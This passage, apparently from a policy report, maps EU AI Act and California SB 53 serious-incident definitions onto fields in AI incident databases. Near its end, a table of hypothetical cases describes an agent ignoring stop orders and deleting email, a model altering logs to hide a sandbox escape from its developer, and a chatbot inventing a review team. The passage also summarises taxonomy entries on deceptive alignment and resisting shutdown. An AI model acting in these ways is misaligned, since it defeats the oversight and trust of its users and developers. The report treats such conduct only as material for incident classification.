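For property, the main test is whether the damage leaves the thing unfit for its intended purpose. The repair cost or loss of value should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but this is not decisive. A delivery robot that wrecks a €1,000 bicycle can therefore meet the draft's test, although the Commission would also weigh cultural significance, people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on effects. The test suits physical objects but is hard to apply to a deleted database or stolen cryptocurrency, which may have no purchase price or intended use in this sense. California's definition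 expressly includes intangible property.

The draft sets no minimum numerical threshold for environmental harm. It refers to existing EU directives, where the relevant facts are the earlier condition of the environment and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage.

### Two duties to report

Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, which may not be where the company is based.

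The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. So the 15 days may start when an employer notices discriminatory results, before the software company has heard of them. In its draft, the European Commission expects deployers to inform the provider within 24 hours.

The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people across several member states. The Commission interprets the term to mean a serious incident that is also widespread, so likely harm alone would not trigger a report.

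For medical devices, and for providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires reports only of incidents under the rights clause. In its draft, the Commission applies this exception to AI systems that help run critical infrastructure. If such a system destroyed a substation, the report would go to other authorities under cybersecurity or resilience rules. The provider would report under Article 73 only if, for example, the system cut power to low-income areas first. This is difficult to reconcile with an earlier passage of the draft, where the Commission tells providers to treat some infrastructure disruptions as serious incidents under the AI Act. Whether or not the exception applies, a coder would still record the event as a serious incident, and only the answer on the duty to report would change.

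Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with **systemic risk**, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as risk that is specific to the most capable models and has effects that can spread at scale. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

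If a general-purpose chatbot encourages a user to attempt suicide and the user dies, the event may well be a serious incident, but whether anyone must report it may depend on the underlying model. Article 73 probably does not apply, because talking to the public is not in itself a high-risk use. Article 55 applies if the model carries systemic risk. If the chatbot uses a smaller company's model without systemic risk, there may be no duty to report the incident.

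The two routes have also begun to converge. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it reports incidents with that system to the AI Office instead of national authorities. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. A frontier developer that sells its own recruitment tool would then report to the AI Office under both articles, while a start-up selling a similar tool built on the same model would report to a national authority.

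Fines are larger in the EU than in California. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum for breaching Article 73 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) puts the limit for model providers at 3% of turnover as well.

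### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system", yet Article 55 applies the term to providers of models. The Act distinguishes models from systems. Under recital 97, which the European Commission cites in its answers to frequently asked questions, a model is a component that becomes a system only with further parts, such as a user interface. The draft guidance acknowledges the mismatch and refers model providers to a code of practice and to separate guidelines.

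For most public incidents this makes little difference. According to the Commission's answers, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, so it counts as a system. An incident in which a customer's agent destroys property therefore involves a system to which the definition can apply.

The gap matters when an event concerns a model without an interface, such as stolen weights on a disk. A half-trained model inside a company's training software is a borderline case, because that software might make the model a system. On a strict reading, Article 55 requires a report only when a system containing the model has an incident. On a looser reading, "model" replaces "system" wherever the duty concerns models.

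The strict reading fits the text better, since Article 55 asks for "relevant information about serious incidents", which a model provider can supply about somebody else's product. But nobody else could report a failure inside a developer's own laboratory, so the looser reading fits the purpose better. A record can serve both readings if it names the model and the system in separate fields and marks the system as "none" when there was only a model, since a blank field would hide the absence of a system.

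### The Code of Practice and stolen weights

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that model providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 turns the single sentence in Article 55 into a procedure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, including before release, and file their first report by a deadline that depends on the kind of event.

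| Kind of event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits match Article 73. The five-day limit has no counterpart there, and a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). A harm is hard to identify if someone copies a model's weights and does nothing with them. The developer would struggle to claim serious harm to property, because its own copy still works and is therefore undamaged under the Commission's usability test.

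The deadline could therefore set a faster schedule only for breaches that also lead to a listed harm, or it could commit signatories to report breaches even when no listed harm follows. The first reading would keep the Code within the definition, but the deadline would then have little effect, because a developer rarely knows within five days what a thief has done with the weights. The second reading is more natural, and act legal's list supports it by putting breaches in a category of their own alongside the harms.

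The Code cannot widen the Act, so a developer that has not signed the Code is bound only by Article 55 and the statutory definition. For weight theft without further harm, a coder should answer "probably not" under the Act, and "yes" under the Code if the developer has signed it.

The Code also covers near misses but doesn't require a separate report for each one. Hennis finds the term in three of the Code's measures, where near misses can prompt a developer to reassess its safety framework, update its report on a model, or identify new risks. According to act legal's account of Commitment 9, a full incident report should also include patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. So the AI Office may learn of near misses, but as background to an incident that did cause harm.

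### Two templates

The Commission has published a reporting form for each route. The one for high-risk systems came out as a draft with the September 2025 guidance. OlarteMoure describes five sections, which begin with administrative information, data on the system and details of the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the model providers' form to November 4, 2025, and reports that its fields follow Commitment 9. act legal lists nine items:

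1. start and end dates, or the best estimate;
2. the harm, and the person or group harmed;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model;
5. evidence of the model's part in the incident;
6. the provider's response;
7. what the provider recommends that authorities do;
8. a root-cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. related patterns from monitoring.

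The Article 73 form is organised around a system and the Code's form around a model, so a public record that names only one of them will be hard to match to the other kind of filing. The forms also cover different periods. Under Article 73, a provider can file an incomplete report and finish it later. Under the Code, the first seven items go into the initial report, updates follow every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. act legal would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, and implies that the form has none.

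California's form has only four items, but two of them have no counterpart among the EU's nine: the reasons the event qualifies under the law, and whether it was associated with internal use. The EU items give an investigator much more information, and their start and end dates suit incidents that last for weeks better than California's single date does. But they do not require a provider to say which clause of the definition it thinks the event met, so even someone with access to the report might have to code the event again.

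### What applies in late 2026

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the drafts on September 26 and invited comments until November 7. When the Commission proposed amendments to the Act later that November, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft has visible gaps, which Latham & Watkins took as a sign that its scope might change. Coders can use the draft's interpretations as working conventions, as long as each answer cites the draft and its date.

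It is not straightforward whether Article 73 now applies. Regulation 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, a few days before most of the Act was due to apply. It postpones the main rules on high-risk systems, in Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. But it does not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as the start date.

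The duty formally began in August, but it covers almost nothing yet because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. The European Union also rewrote Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already on the market before the new dates, the Act's rules, apart from the prohibitions, now apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool on sale today therefore falls outside Article 73 until December 2027, and possibly for years longer if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

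Article 111(2) still applies even if legislators who postponed some provisions by number meant the others to apply on time. For a 2026 event involving a high-risk system, the best value for the Article 73 duty is "probably not yet in effect". The answers about harm are still worth recording because they don't depend on the start date.

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but according to the European Commission's answers, providers of models already on the market before that day have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A database therefore needs to record the date when the developer first placed the model on the EU market. Article 55 is probably the only EU provision that creates a duty to report events in 2026, and the draft guidance, which covers a different reporting duty, expressly excludes it. The draft's readings of "serious" and "irreversible" are still the best available for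 coding incidents that involve model providers, since both duties use the same definition and Latham & Watkins suggest that companies use the draft as a reference point for both.

In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met Article 3(49) and notes that the Commission did not name the article under which OpenAI filed. Signatories of the Code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so they have less to lose by filing when it is unclear whether an event meets the definition. A database should therefore record that a report was filed, and leave the field for official findings empty until an authority makes one. More reports may follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning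 both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### What only one law covers

The comparison below uses the draft guidance to interpret the EU terms. For California's clause 2, it uses the narrow reading, under which the harm itself must pass the catastrophic threshold. "Enough" means that the harm or event satisfies its part of the definition, but the incident must still meet the conditions on cause and type of AI.

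| Condition | EU: Article 3(49) | California: section 22757.11(d) | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not required | Required in every clause | California only |
| One death | Enough | Enough only after unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control | Both, but the EU more broadly |
| Minor bodily injury | Not serious enough | Enough in the same two situations | California only |
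| Serious psychological disease | Enough | Unclear whether this is "bodily injury" | EU; California uncertain |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with nobody hurt | Enough | Enough only as part of a catastrophic risk with over $1 billion in property damage | EU only, below $1 billion |
| Breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Enough if on a large scale | Not a condition | EU only |
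| Serious harm to property | Enough; repair cost or lost value should exceed 5% of the purchase price | Enough only above $1 billion, as part of a catastrophic risk | EU only, below $1 billion |
| Serious harm to the environment | Enough | Not a condition | EU only |
| Model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, with no harm | Not enough | Enough, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception | California only |
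| Theft of model weights, with no further harm | Probably not enough, though Code signatories have five days to report it | Not enough | Neither |
| Other near misses | Not enough | Not enough | Neither |

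## Matching the harm clauses to existing database fields

Harm is the easier half of the crosswalk because people built incident databases to record it. Coders have already counted deaths, rated damage or marked rights violations for hundreds of incidents. But they used several schemes with different scales, and work on the most useful one stopped before either law required reporting.

### What the databases already record

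Editors of the AI Incident Database fill in the same core record for every incident. Atherton and McGregor list its fields as title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed parties, implicated systems and an optional editor's note. The record has no field for casualties, type of harm or severity. If a robot kills a warehouse worker, the death appears only as text in the title and description. The shared vocabulary includes a few kinds of harm, such as "Privacy" and "Environmental quality", but editors enter these in the field for harmed parties.

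More detail comes from taxonomies, which are extra sets of fields that outside groups design and contribute. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has entries for three:

- CSETv1 is the second edition of a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.
- Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers the technical reasons why a system failed.
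- The MIT AI Risk Repository supplies a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy, which sorts incidents by area of risk.

CSET's first edition, CSETv0, still has its own page. MIT researchers also run the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to apply the MIT taxonomies and a separate severity scale to AIID records.

| Scheme | Fields and values that bear on harm | Records covered |
|---|---|---|
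| AIID core record | Harmed or nearly harmed parties; description (free text) | Every incident |
| CSETv0 | Severity (negligible, minor, moderate, severe, critical, unclear); harm caused, near miss or unclear; harm type; lives lost (true, false, unclear); total financial cost; infrastructure sectors; laws covering the incident | 100 incidents |
| CSETv1 | Number killed; number injured; tangible harm level (event, near-miss, issue, unclear); infrastructure sectors; rights violation; clear link to the technology (yes, no, maybe) | Nearly 300 incidents |
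| GMF | No harm fields; goals, technologies and technical failures, each "known" or "potential" | Some incidents |
| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | No harm fields; entity (human, AI, other), intent (intentional, unintentional, other), timing (before deployment, after deployment, other); seven risk domains | All AIID incidents, through the tracker |
| MIT severity scale | Ten types of harm, each scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) | All AIID incidents, through the tracker |
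| OECD monitor (AIM) | Harm type; severity; affected stakeholders | Every event |
| OECD reporting framework | Harm type, severity and link to the AI system, among 29 criteria | A template for reports |

CSETv1 has the most useful harm fields. According to CSET, its annotators applied them between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work. The nearly 300 incidents they covered make up about a fifth of the AIID as of mid-2026, and all predate the reporting duties in both laws. For current events, coders can therefore reuse CSETv1's definitions but almost none of its data.

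Its main division is between tangible and intangible harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines tangible harm as material and observable: injury or death, financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. It illustrates the levels of tangible harm with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. It is a near-miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later. Both laws' harm conditions require a harm event. A near-miss or issue is coded "no" for tangible harm, though the same event could still involve a breach of rights.

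GMF doesn't cover harm, but the way it records uncertainty is worth borrowing. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a "known" label is almost certainly correct and a "potential" label is probably correct. Annotators can attach the passage that supports each label and explain their reasoning. No other scheme in the table calls for the supporting passage.

The MIT domain taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, notes that it therefore has no categories for loss of life, financial loss or property damage, and describes a severity scale that covers these harms. The scale's ten types of harm are physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, violation of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms,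 and privacy infringement. One call to the language model summarises the incident and lists the reported harms. A second call rates their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused misclassifications.

Accounts differ on how much of the AIID has been classified. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the full AIID, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its pipeline has classified all the incidents, and its page *How is AI harming us?* gives the number as 1,600. Sidhu and colleagues were probably counting only classifications stored in the AIID. One tracker page refers to 13 harm categories, while the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) still uses ten. A coder who copies a tracker score should record the date and the version of the scale.

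The tracker also assigns each incident an "EU AI Act risk level", from minimal to unacceptable, based on the kind of system involved. The level does not measure how serious the incident was, since a chatbot in the limited-risk tier can contribute to a death and a high-risk recruitment tool can fail without hurting anyone.

According to the OECD, AIM's language model fills in the harm type, severity, affected stakeholders, and country. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is a separate template that governments can adopt for their own reports. Its drafters started with 88 criteria and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the system and the incident. Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting* counts four criteria on the details of harm and nine on metadata such as the title and supporting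 material.

### Five grades of match

A legal crosswalk needs five grades of match, rather than the three that were enough for the school nurse's log, because a field that covers too much and a field that covers too little lead to opposite mistakes.

| Grade | Relation between field and condition | If the field is "yes", the condition is | If the field is "no", the condition is |
|---|---|---|---|
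| Exact | Both cover the same events | Yes | No |
| Field broader | The field covers every event that meets the condition, and others | Unknown | No |
| Field narrower | The field covers only some of the events that meet the condition | Yes | Unknown |
| Partial | The two overlap, and each covers events the other misses | Unknown | Unknown |
| None | No field records the condition | Unknown | Unknown |

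The grade determines which answers a coder can copy from the database and which require rereading the reports. CSETv1 annotators count every injury "regardless of their severity level", according to the codebook, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, so a lost limb and a scraped elbow count equally. That makes the field broader than the EU's condition of serious injury. A count of zero rules out serious injury, but for any higher count the coder has to check the reports for severity. The same field is an exact match for California's "bodily injury", which has no minimum severity. A field therefore needs a separate grade for each legal condition it is compared with.

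CSETv0's field for lives lost has the opposite problem, because it is narrower than the condition even though its name suggests an exact match. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators entered "false" if there was no evidence that anyone had died. An incident coded "true" meets the condition, but a "false" may mean only that the early news reports didn't mention a death.

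A partial match still has a use. It cannot settle an answer, but it can help a coder decide which records to read first.

### What the OECD and EU definitions share

The OECD's definition of an AI incident lists the same four harms as the EU's definition, in the same order and in much the same words. Both definitions also cover harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to.

| OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | Difference |
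|---|---|---|
| Injury or harm to health | Death, or serious harm to health | The EU adds "serious" |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU adds "serious and irreversible" |
| Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations protecting fundamental rights | The EU limits the source of law and omits labour and intellectual property as separate headings |
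| Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment | The EU adds "serious" and omits communities |

On this comparison, nearly every EU serious incident is also an OECD incident. AIM's incident label is therefore broader overall than the EU definition, and a coder can use it as a first filter to set aside hazards.

The filter can miss real incidents because the OECD's pipeline gives each event the most common label among its articles. If one article reports that a patient died and two later ones discuss what such systems might do to other patients, the event could be labelled a hazard and the death left off the list of incidents. A coder looking for serious incidents should at least search the hazards for words such as "died" and "hospital".

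The definitions also differ on whether something has to go wrong with the system. The OECD definition includes harm from the "use" of a system, so a deepfake tool that works as designed can be involved in an incident, whereas the EU definition requires an incident or malfunction. AIM will therefore contain many cases of misuse that meet the EU's harm condition but not its malfunction condition.

OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines two tiers above the ordinary incident, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster", and reproduces the EU's proposed definition in an annex. A single database field marking records as "serious AI incidents" would come close to covering everything in the EU definition except rights.

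California's harm conditions have no such counterpart in the databases' definitions. But several of them depend on simple facts or numbers, so they are easier to match than the EU's adjectives.

### The crosswalk for harm

The table lists the closest existing field for each condition. The grades measure only how closely the definitions match, so even when a CSETv1 field is an exact match, the coder still has to fill it in for any recent incident.

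| Legal condition | Closest existing field | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person died (EU; California clauses 1 and 3) | CSETv1: number killed | Exact | Any number above zero is enough |
| Bodily injury (California clauses 1 and 3) | CSETv1: number injured | Exact | Neither sets a minimum |
| Serious physical injury (EU) | CSETv1: number injured | Field broader | Includes scrapes and bruises |
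| Serious psychological disease (EU) | CSETv0: harm type, "psychological harm" | Field broader | Includes milder distress and harm that nearly happened |
| Any harm (California clause 2, broad reading) | CSETv1: tangible harm level, "event" | Field narrower | Leaves out intangible harm |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | CSETv1: infrastructure sectors affected | Partial | "Affected" is looser than "disrupted", and lists of sectors differ |
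| The disruption was serious (EU) | MIT: infrastructure damage above 1 | Field broader | Includes limited damage and infrastructure that is not critical |
| The disruption was irreversible (EU) | None | None | No scheme records recovery |
| Breach of EU obligations on fundamental rights | CSETv1: rights violation | Partial | Covers norms outside EU law and misses some breaches of it |
| The breach was on a large scale (Commission's reading) | None | None | Existing counts cover only deaths and injuries |
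| Serious harm to property (EU) | MIT: property damage above 1 | Field broader | Includes limited damage |
| Serious harm to the environment (EU) | MIT: environmental damage above 1 | Field broader | Includes limited damage |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured (California) | CSETv1: number killed plus number injured | Field broader | Includes minor injuries |
| Over $1 billion in property damage or loss (California) | CSETv0: total financial cost | Field broader | Can include other costs |
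| All the harm came from one incident (California) | AIID: incident number | Partial | One record can cover many events, and one event can have two records |
| The AI system caused the harm, directly or indirectly (EU) | CSETv1: clear link to the technology | Partial | Requires a direct link but accepts a weaker counterfactual |

The field for deaths is an exact match, but it can still miss some deaths. Under the CSETv1 codebook, the numbers killed and injured must be zero unless the harm is to physical health or safety. If a user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, an annotator who files the harm as psychological would have to enter zero deaths. Hoffmann and Frase list psychological harm as intangible, but they also say that intangible harm can lead to tangible harm, which suggests that the death should count. A coder should enter every death and separately record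 any psychological harm that led to it.

Illness raises a similar problem. If a system fails to detect a patient's cancer, the patient has suffered harm to health, but an annotator might not call that patient "injured". Coding the EU condition requires a count of people whose health was harmed, whatever the mechanism.

Existing database fields cover psychological disease less well than the EU's other health conditions. CSETv0 has a value for psychological harm, which annotators used for 18 of its 100 incidents. CSETv1 records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase left psychological harm for a possible later edition, and the ten categories of the MIT scale also omit it. This gap matters because chatbots are a plausible cause of psychological disease.

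Environmental harm already has a database field, but according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Coders can also check the AIID's "Environmental quality" value, which editors use only when an incident materially degrades the environment. Editors do not have to add newer vocabulary to old records, so a record without the value is an "unknown".

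### Serious and irreversible

Several schemes have a severity scale, but none of the scales can be used to determine whether an incident is serious under the EU's rules. CSETv0 annotators rated an incident "severe" if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or nearly did. They gave the same rating if it significantly disrupted financial, property, social or political interests on a regional or national scale, or nearly did. A "severe" rating therefore doesn't show whether anyone was killed or harmed.

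CSETv0's separate field for near misses should resolve this, but its value is "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents. CSETv1 has no severity field. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread in later versions, but CSET stopped annotating the year after they published.

The MIT scale scores each type of harm separately, so a coder can read the property score independently of the physical harm score. But Mylius does not claim that a given score means the same in each category, so there is no reason to expect one cut-off, such as 3, to mark the start of "serious" in all of them. Each type of harm would need its own cut-off, tested against the draft guidance.

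Recording the facts that the guidance relies on, such as a hospital stay or the cost of a repair, is simpler than assigning a single severity score. Coders can use these facts to decide whether an incident is "serious". If the final guidance changes the test, they can apply the new one to the same facts, whereas with only a score they would have to reread the reports.

Irreversibility is harder to match, because recovery happens after the event and often after the news coverage. Suppose an AI system's error destroys a power substation, and engineers restore power two days later by rerouting it. CSETv0's ending date might be the day power was restored, even though the replacement substation takes three years to build. Under the draft guidance, those three years are a sign that the disruption was irreversible.

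The AIID has some evidence on whether harm was reversible in its incident responses, which people don't usually treat as data on harm. Editors can attach these responses to an incident, and one type, "correction", includes restoring an account or replacing a defective filing. A recorded correction suggests that at least part of the harm was reversible. A missing one is very weak evidence that the harm was permanent, since reporters seldom return to a story to check on repairs.

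A recovery field should state what was damaged, how far it has recovered, and the date of that information. If someone restores a service in April, the entry "Not restored as of March 3" remains accurate, but "Irreversible: yes" may not.

### Fifty people and a billion dollars

Applying the thresholds in California's SB 53 requires numbers. A category can replace a number only if one of its boundaries falls exactly on the threshold, and the existing scales were not designed for SB 53. CSETv0 distinguishes "a small number" of people killed from "many", and 51 could be either. The top level of the scale MIT FutureTech used in a related expert survey starts above one million deaths. The scale's bands for money extend beyond $100 billion, so a loss just over California's $1 billion threshold would fall below the top level.

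CSETv1's two counts get much closer. Let D be the number of deaths, I the number of people injured in any way, and S the number seriously injured. California's condition is D + S > 50. Since S can't be less than zero or more than I, the counts settle many cases without anyone deciding what "serious" means:

```
D > 50          ->  yes
D + I <= 50     ->  no
anything else   ->  unknown until someone counts the serious injuries
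```

An early AIID record and one of the reports behind it give different casualty figures. A robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and the fumes injured Amazon workers. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record and two of the reports. The AIID's description lists 24 workers in hospital, while one report's headline lists 54 workers treated and one in critical condition. That report's first sentence could be read as giving a total of 55 people.

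No frontier model was involved, so SB 53 could never have applied, but the incident shows how the result depends on which injuries are counted. With no deaths and at least 54 people injured, the rule returns "unknown", because the incident passes the threshold if every treated worker counts as seriously injured but fails if only the 24 in hospital do. A coder who read only the description would mistake 24 for the total number injured and enter a firm "no" on that basis. The count has to come from the reports, and the record should show which report each figure came from.

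Some records need a range instead of a single count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching records for 2025, containing between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six of the records described individual cases, and three were composite narratives, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. CSETv1 has a field for whether any quantity is an estimate, but it doesn't record how uncertain the estimate is. Recording a minimum and a maximum would show the uncertainty and fit the rule above. A "yes" requires the minimum number of deaths to exceed 50, and a "no" requires the maximum total to be 50 or less.

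Those records also show that an AIID incident number does not reliably correspond to a "single incident" under SB 53. A record can summarise thousands of separate conversations. Atherton and McGregor also allow one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it, so adding up casualties across records could count the same people twice.

The databases have fewer usable fields for financial loss. CSETv0 had a field for total financial cost, but CSETv1's codebook has no equivalent. Hoffmann and Frase do mention the size of a financial loss as a detail that users might want to add. If a complete total is $1 billion or less, the property component cannot exceed $1 billion, so the condition fails. A larger total does not show that the condition is met, because it may include lost sales or a fall in the share price, and California excludes the latter.

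The MIT scale divides the relevant losses among property damage, infrastructure damage and financial loss, and scores in these categories can't be added up to a dollar figure. California's definition also covers intangible property, including theft of intellectual property. Hoffmann and Frase class such theft as intangible harm, which CSETv1 does not record. A coder needs to record the amount, currency and source for each kind of loss separately, and can then add up the losses that the statute covers.

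### Direct and indirect causes

AIID editors admit an incident only if it passes a causal test, which resembles the "but for" test in the Commission's draft guidance. Every record therefore has the same result, so coders cannot use it to separate strong cases from weak ones.

CSETv1's field does separate harms caused by an AI system's behavior from harms that only involve an AI system. Hoffmann and Frase do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi as an AI harm, because the driverless metro train hit a wall after staff failed to apply its brakes following maintenance. They do count a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. The EU test would probably give the same results.

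The CSETv1 and EU tests for linking a harm to AI differ in borderline cases. CSETv1 requires a direct and clear link, while the EU accepts an indirect one. But the codebook's "yes" requires only that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. Hoffmann and Frase themselves write that the harm would not have occurred, and the Commission's draft accepts "probably would not". A "maybe" in CSETv1 means the link is unclear, which could describe a case where the link is reasonably likely and the provider has to report, or one where the link is merely possible.

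The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker comes closer to the EU's wording because it scores the severity of direct and indirect harm separately. Either kind can satisfy the EU definition, so a coder should check both scores. The MIT causal taxonomy records who or what caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. It does not record how strongly the evidence connects the system to the harm, which limits its use here.

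The strength of the evidence and the route from system to harm need separate fields. GMF's "known" and "potential" are a good start for a graded scale of evidence, because a label that is "probably" correct is close to the "reasonably likely" link that triggers an EU report. CSETv1's autonomy field can help record the route, since its third level covers systems that give information to a person who then decides. Evidence can be strong for indirect harm, as when a doctor relied on a wrong medical scan, or weak for direct harm, as when nobody can tell whether the software or the driver was steering before a crash.

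### Breaches of rights

The EU's rights clause covers only infringements of legal obligations, whereas news reports usually describe what happened to people. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of the Dutch Tax Authority, which wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud using a risk model that treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Journalists discovered this in 2018, and a CSETv1 annotator could mark financial loss and differential treatment straight away from their reporting. Courts and regulators would have to decide whether the authority had infringed an obligation under EU law.

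CSETv1's rights field covers violations of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. Not all of these are legal obligations, and fewer are obligations under EU law, so the field does not show whether an incident meets the EU clause. Hoffmann and Frase also chose not to separate actual from potential harm for intangible types, because reports rarely contain enough detail. They left privacy for a later edition, so CSETv1 may have no value for an unlawful disclosure of personal data, an obvious candidate for the EU clause. The MIT scale has a privacy category.

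A coder should also start from all the annotated records, not just the subset that meets CSET's own definition of AI harm. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, only 6 of the 15 annotated incidents from education meet that definition, but the EU AI Act treats education as a high-risk use, so the coder should search all 15.

No scheme counts the people whose rights were affected, and that count is needed to apply the Commission's large-scale reading. For example, CSETv1's field for differential treatment has the same value whether a system disadvantaged one applicant or ten thousand.

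The closest existing field to a legal one is CSETv0's "laws covering the incident", which lists laws under which those involved "may face legal liability". It suits a first pass because a coder can use it to identify which authority's decisions to look for, but it doesn't establish a breach. CSETv1 has a stricter rule for discrimination, under which annotators mark "yes" only on clear evidence and "unsure" if accounts conflict. That rule would suit the whole clause.

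The wording of AIID titles can also help identify incidents where a court or regulator found a violation. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a lawsuit is pending, and to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged after a settlement without an admission. Editors state the violation directly once a court or regulator formally finds one. A search for titles without "allegedly" or "reportedly" would return some of these findings, along with cases where a company admitted the event but no authority decided whether it broke the law.

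## Clauses on loss of control, deception and model weights that have no matching field

Most of the harm conditions have at least a rough match in some database. SB 53's other conditions concern what a model did and in what setting, and the general-purpose databases have almost no fields for them. Researchers have recently built trackers that record such behaviour directly and match these conditions more closely. This gap matters little for the EU definition, which specifies harms but not how they must occur.

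### One MIT category for several legal conditions

Subdomain 7.1 of the MIT domain taxonomy, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is the best candidate among the schemes applied to the AIID. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper that presents the taxonomy, describes the risk as severe and permanent harm from AI systems that have objectives in conflict with human ones and evade human control. Subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities, including deception, so a deceptive model could fit either subdomain.

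The repository groups several different risks under 7.1. The 7.1 entries on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from the repository, include one on society losing the ability to constrain AI agents, one on systems that obscure their activities or resist shutdown, and one on deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developer's goals but pursues different ones after release. This grouping suits a review of the literature on risk, but it puts SB 53's third and fourth clauses together even though only the third requires an injury.

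The examples below assume a frontier model. The MIT classifications are likely ones, and a coder could dispute some of them.

| Event | MIT subdomain | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores orders to stop and deletes a user's email | 7.1 | Clause 3 fails because nobody is hurt |
| A model alters a log to hide from its developer that it has left its sandbox | 7.1 or 7.2 | Clause 4, if the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
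| The same model does the same thing in a test designed to elicit it | 7.1 or 7.2 | Excluded from clause 4 |
| A chatbot invents a review team to placate a customer | 7.1, 7.2 or 7.3 | No clause |
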